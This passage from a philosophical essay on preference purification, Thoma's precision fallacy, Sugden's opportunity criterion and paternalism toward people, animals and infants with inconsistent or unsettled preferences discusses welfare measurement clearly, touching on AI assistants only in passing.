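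The best argument for the method is that it can find a true ranking hidden by errors. The method works if, for any two options, the person chooses the one she truly prefers more often than the other when both are available. Apesteguia and Ballester show that several standard models of random error meet this condition. Lu and Netzer extend the result to consumers choosing how much of each good to buy, and find that some models meet a similar condition while others don't. People who often overlook good options or have a systematic weakness can violate the condition. If Clara is tempted and the canteen usually displays its cake, she will eat cake more often than soup, and the method will wrongly rank cake higher.

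A ranking's total indicates how badly it fits someone's choices. Apesteguia and Ballester recommend more caution when even the best-fitting ranking has a high total. But a ranking can fit someone's choices fairly well without being one she has.

### Thoma's precision fallacy

An economist might answer that the person ought to have a complete ranking, whether or not she has one, and that we should use the one she ought to have. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, grants that people ought to have complete, transitive and stable preferences, and shows that the economist's conclusion still doesn't follow. These are different claims:

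- She ought to have some precise ranking.
- There is some precise ranking that she ought to have.

Similarly, a passenger ought to sit in some seat during take-off, but if nobody has assigned the seats, there is no particular seat she ought to sit in.

Thoma's main example is someone looking for a flat. Flat A is small, tastefully furnished and close to work, but far from nature. Flat B is large, tacky and close to nature, but has a long commute. The renter picks A after an annoying journey and B after seeing pictures of the countryside in the estate agent's office, although she doesn't think either should affect her choice. Her individual desires may be precise, and she may value every extra square metre, but she may have no settled view about how much extra commuting a given amount of space is worth.

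Calling her indifferent wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose she is choosing between a flat near nature and one in a city block that has flats of every size. The largest flat in the block is clearly better than the one near nature, and the smallest may be clearly worse. If she had a precise ranking, there would be an exact size at which flats in the block became better. Her desires may not determine that size, just as an extra $1,000 may not settle a choice between two careers.

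Desires can also be vague. Replacing one ornate golden door handle doesn't turn a tacky flat into a tasteful one, but replacing enough fittings does. In a long series of flats that each differ by one fitting, a renter who wants a tasteful flat could be indifferent between each flat and the next, yet prefer the last to the first. To have a consistent ranking, she would have to prefer some flat to the one before it even though she sees no difference in how tasteful they are. Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. Someone who follows Allais's pattern can become consistent by being more or less cautious, and Thoma thinks there is often no psychological fact about which would be truer to her.

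In such cases, a person could satisfy the requirement by refining her desires or by picking a ranking arbitrarily and sticking to it. Thoma argues that even after she picks a ranking, what is best for her may be indeterminate, because the desires behind her choices are still vague.

Economists who overlook this may correct people who are not making a mistake. If the renter switches between A and B and loses nothing by switching, she isn't acting against her interests. Economists can also substitute their own values where people have no settled preference. Thoma notes that writers on nudging tend to assume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and that using prospect theory to correct people's choices imposes risk neutrality on them.

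Thoma thinks Bernheim and Rangel avoid this criticism because they leave options unranked when a person's choices vary without a clear mistake. Economists can also avoid it by openly using an objective standard, such as health, to rank what the person's desires leave unranked. But they would then not be measuring only what is good for her by her own standards, and Thoma wants any such standard to be transparent and subject to democratic control. Independent evidence of an inner rational agent would also answer the criticism, but Thoma finds such an agent implausible. Finally, economists could ask people to settle on a ranking themselves, but this would be impractical for large populations and would make purification unnecessary.

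The same objection applies to the closest-ranking method if we use it to measure Francene's welfare, because it would assign her a complete ranking that she may have no reason to adopt. Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids the objection less completely than Thoma suggests. If the renter picked flat A arbitrarily the first time and kept picking it out of habit, the rule would rank A above B, although none of her desires favoured A. Similarly, if Francene had picked Los Angeles from all three cities, the rule would have ranked it above New York, and New York above San Francisco. Whichever city she picks from the full set ranks highest, even if she picks it on a whim. The rule is more trustworthy when we have seen a person choose in many different circumstances.

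Thoma's argument applies only when someone's attitudes are vague or unsettled. She sets aside people with precise desires that only inconsistent preferences could faithfully represent. For them, she says, an economist must either call the desires irrational or stop requiring consistency. If Francene firmly holds all three of her preferences after careful thought, she may be one of these people, and calling her undecided would be misleading.

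### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, proposes to measure welfare without ranking outcomes. As Thoma explains, Sugden counts a person as better off whenever she keeps all her existing options and gains at least one more. He thinks economists should address citizens rather than a benevolent planner, and show each citizen that a proposal is in her own interests. More opportunity can be in someone's interests even if her preferences keep changing.

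If Francene can fly to New York or San Francisco and the airline adds Los Angeles, she is better off by Sugden's standard, whichever city she picks. But if the airline replaces the San Francisco flight with one to Los Angeles, the standard can't rank the two sets of flights, because neither contains the other. This is a serious limitation, since many policies add some options and remove others. The standard would also count the offer of a toothache as a gain, even though she wouldn't want one. And the person who leaves without jam when there are thirty flavours may wish that the shop had stocked two. Sugden could reply that she was free to take the strawberry, but that hardly helps her if the number of flavours is what stopped her from buying any.

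Sugden also rejects Bernheim and Rangel's rule, and groups them with the purifiers, because the comparisons the rule does make are still independent of context. Thoma defends Bernheim and Rangel, arguing that they needn't assume a hidden ranking. If a customer never takes liquorice, wherever it stands on the counter, we can reasonably infer that it serves her desires less well than the other snacks. This seems right, and it lets us compare some outcomes that Sugden's standard can't. But Sugden's standard is useful when an institution has to serve people whose future tastes nobody can predict.

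### Paternalism when there is no answer

Whether anyone may steer a person with unsettled preferences depends on why we should defer to her. Thoma describes several reasons. A person's attitudes may determine what is good for her, or be the best evidence of it. We may also owe her respect as someone entitled to run her own life, even when she is wrong about what is good for her.

Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front of the cafeteria counter. If his attitudes determine what is good for him and they don't settle the matter, giving him fruit makes him neither better nor worse off by his own lights. The manager has to put something at the front, and she can choose fruit because it is healthier without overriding any clear preference of Joe's, as long as she doesn't claim to be carrying out his true wishes. She would need a much stronger justification for removing the cake, because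 he would have to go without it on days when he wants it. If we defer to Joe out of respect for his right to run his own life, we have a further reason to let him settle the matter himself, even arbitrarily.

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman criticise the standard of rationality behind such interventions. They find its consistency requirements too narrow and propose an alternative, "inclusive rationality". *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality* (2025) assesses this alternative. If the usual consistency requirements are not the right standard, Joe's inconsistency gives nobody a reason to correct him. He could still make mistakes that need correcting whichever theory of rationality is right, such as picking up salt instead of sugar.

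### The reasons behind preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think economists and AI researchers are wrong to treat preferences as the basic facts about what people want. A preference shows that someone favours one option, but not why. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, many of which involve concepts such as beauty, humour and health that both describe and evaluate things.

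They suggest modelling a decision in three steps. Francene would first evaluate the cities separately for food, weather and flight price. She would then try to combine these evaluations into a ranking, which might leave some cities unranked. Finally, she would choose a city. Her cycle could come from how she combines her evaluations, as it did for Guala's car buyer.

This approach helps us predict choices a person hasn't faced yet. If we know that Francene likes New York for its food, we have some idea of what she would think of New Orleans, which we couldn't get from her ranking of three other cities. The approach also keeps different values separate when a person has no way to weigh them against each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democracy and risk severe poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Representing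 her preferences by a utility function would require an exact rate of exchange between freedom and security, which she may not have.

But looking for the reasons behind a preference may not settle what someone prefers. The renter's wish for a tasteful flat is a reason, but it is as vague as any preference based on it. Most of the difficulty also lies in combining evaluations, and the model allows this step to fail without saying what we should then do for the person. In discussing how to infer preferences from imperfect behaviour, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues appeal to how people would act if they were more thoughtful and better informed, which raises the problems of ideal-self theories again. Preferences can also be real even though people construct them. Once Francene has weighed food against fares and decided on New York over San Francisco, she does prefer New York.

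Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to a particular role, such as that of a good assistant, instead of trying to satisfy preferences as fully as possible. A good assistant could tell Francene what each city would be like and leave the choice to her.

### Animals and infants

A newborn baby cries when she is hungry and calms down when fed. She has never compared milk with most of the things an adult could rank, and she may not be able to compare options at all. If only creatures with a preference ordering had wants that mattered morally, her hunger would not matter for her sake, which is a good reason to reject that requirement. Jeffrey's weaker condition would not exclude her, because someone with few or no preferences has none that conflict. But it could exclude an animal whose choices form a cycle, such as a dog that picks chicken over fish, fish over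 beef, and beef over chicken. It would still be wrong to let the dog starve, for reasons that don't depend on how it ranks foods.

Having an ordering isn't enough to matter morally either. A chess program may rank every position it considers, but few people think losing is bad for the program. The philosopher Chris Heathwood imagines a being that pursues goals in this way, without finding success attractive or minding failure. He argues that such a being doesn't benefit from achieving its goals, because satisfying a desire benefits someone only if the thing she desires genuinely appeals to her.

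On Luke Roelofs's broader account, what matters is having conscious states that can motivate action, because these give a creature reasons from its own point of view. Hunger, pain and fear can be such states, and so can a judgement that something is worth doing, even in an imagined being that feels neither pleasure nor pain. Roelofs would include the Weather Watchers, who care about the sunshine but can't act. None of these states requires a creature to rank all its options. Someone who accepts Piper's view that cyclic choices express no genuine preference could still agree that the dog wants food and that this matters.

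When wants compete, we need more than a collection of them to decide what to do. If the baby seems both hungry and tired, her parents have to choose between feeding her and letting her sleep, and they will usually rely on what is good for babies. This is the kind of openly objective standard Thoma describes. The standard is much easier to defend for a baby than for Francene, because the baby has no considered view for her parents to override and can't settle the question herself.

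Comparing preferences across creatures is harder still. A utilitarian who wants to add up satisfied preferences needs to know how strong they are, and an ordering doesn't provide that. How much a want takes over a creature's attention may be some guide to the want's strength, although it is unclear whether this works across species. But some comparisons don't need exact numbers. If a shelter can afford either to treat a dog in severe pain or to buy a bored dog a new toy, it should treat the dog in pain. If two dogs are in similar pain, there may be no fact about which of them wants relief more, and the shelter will have to choose for some other reason.
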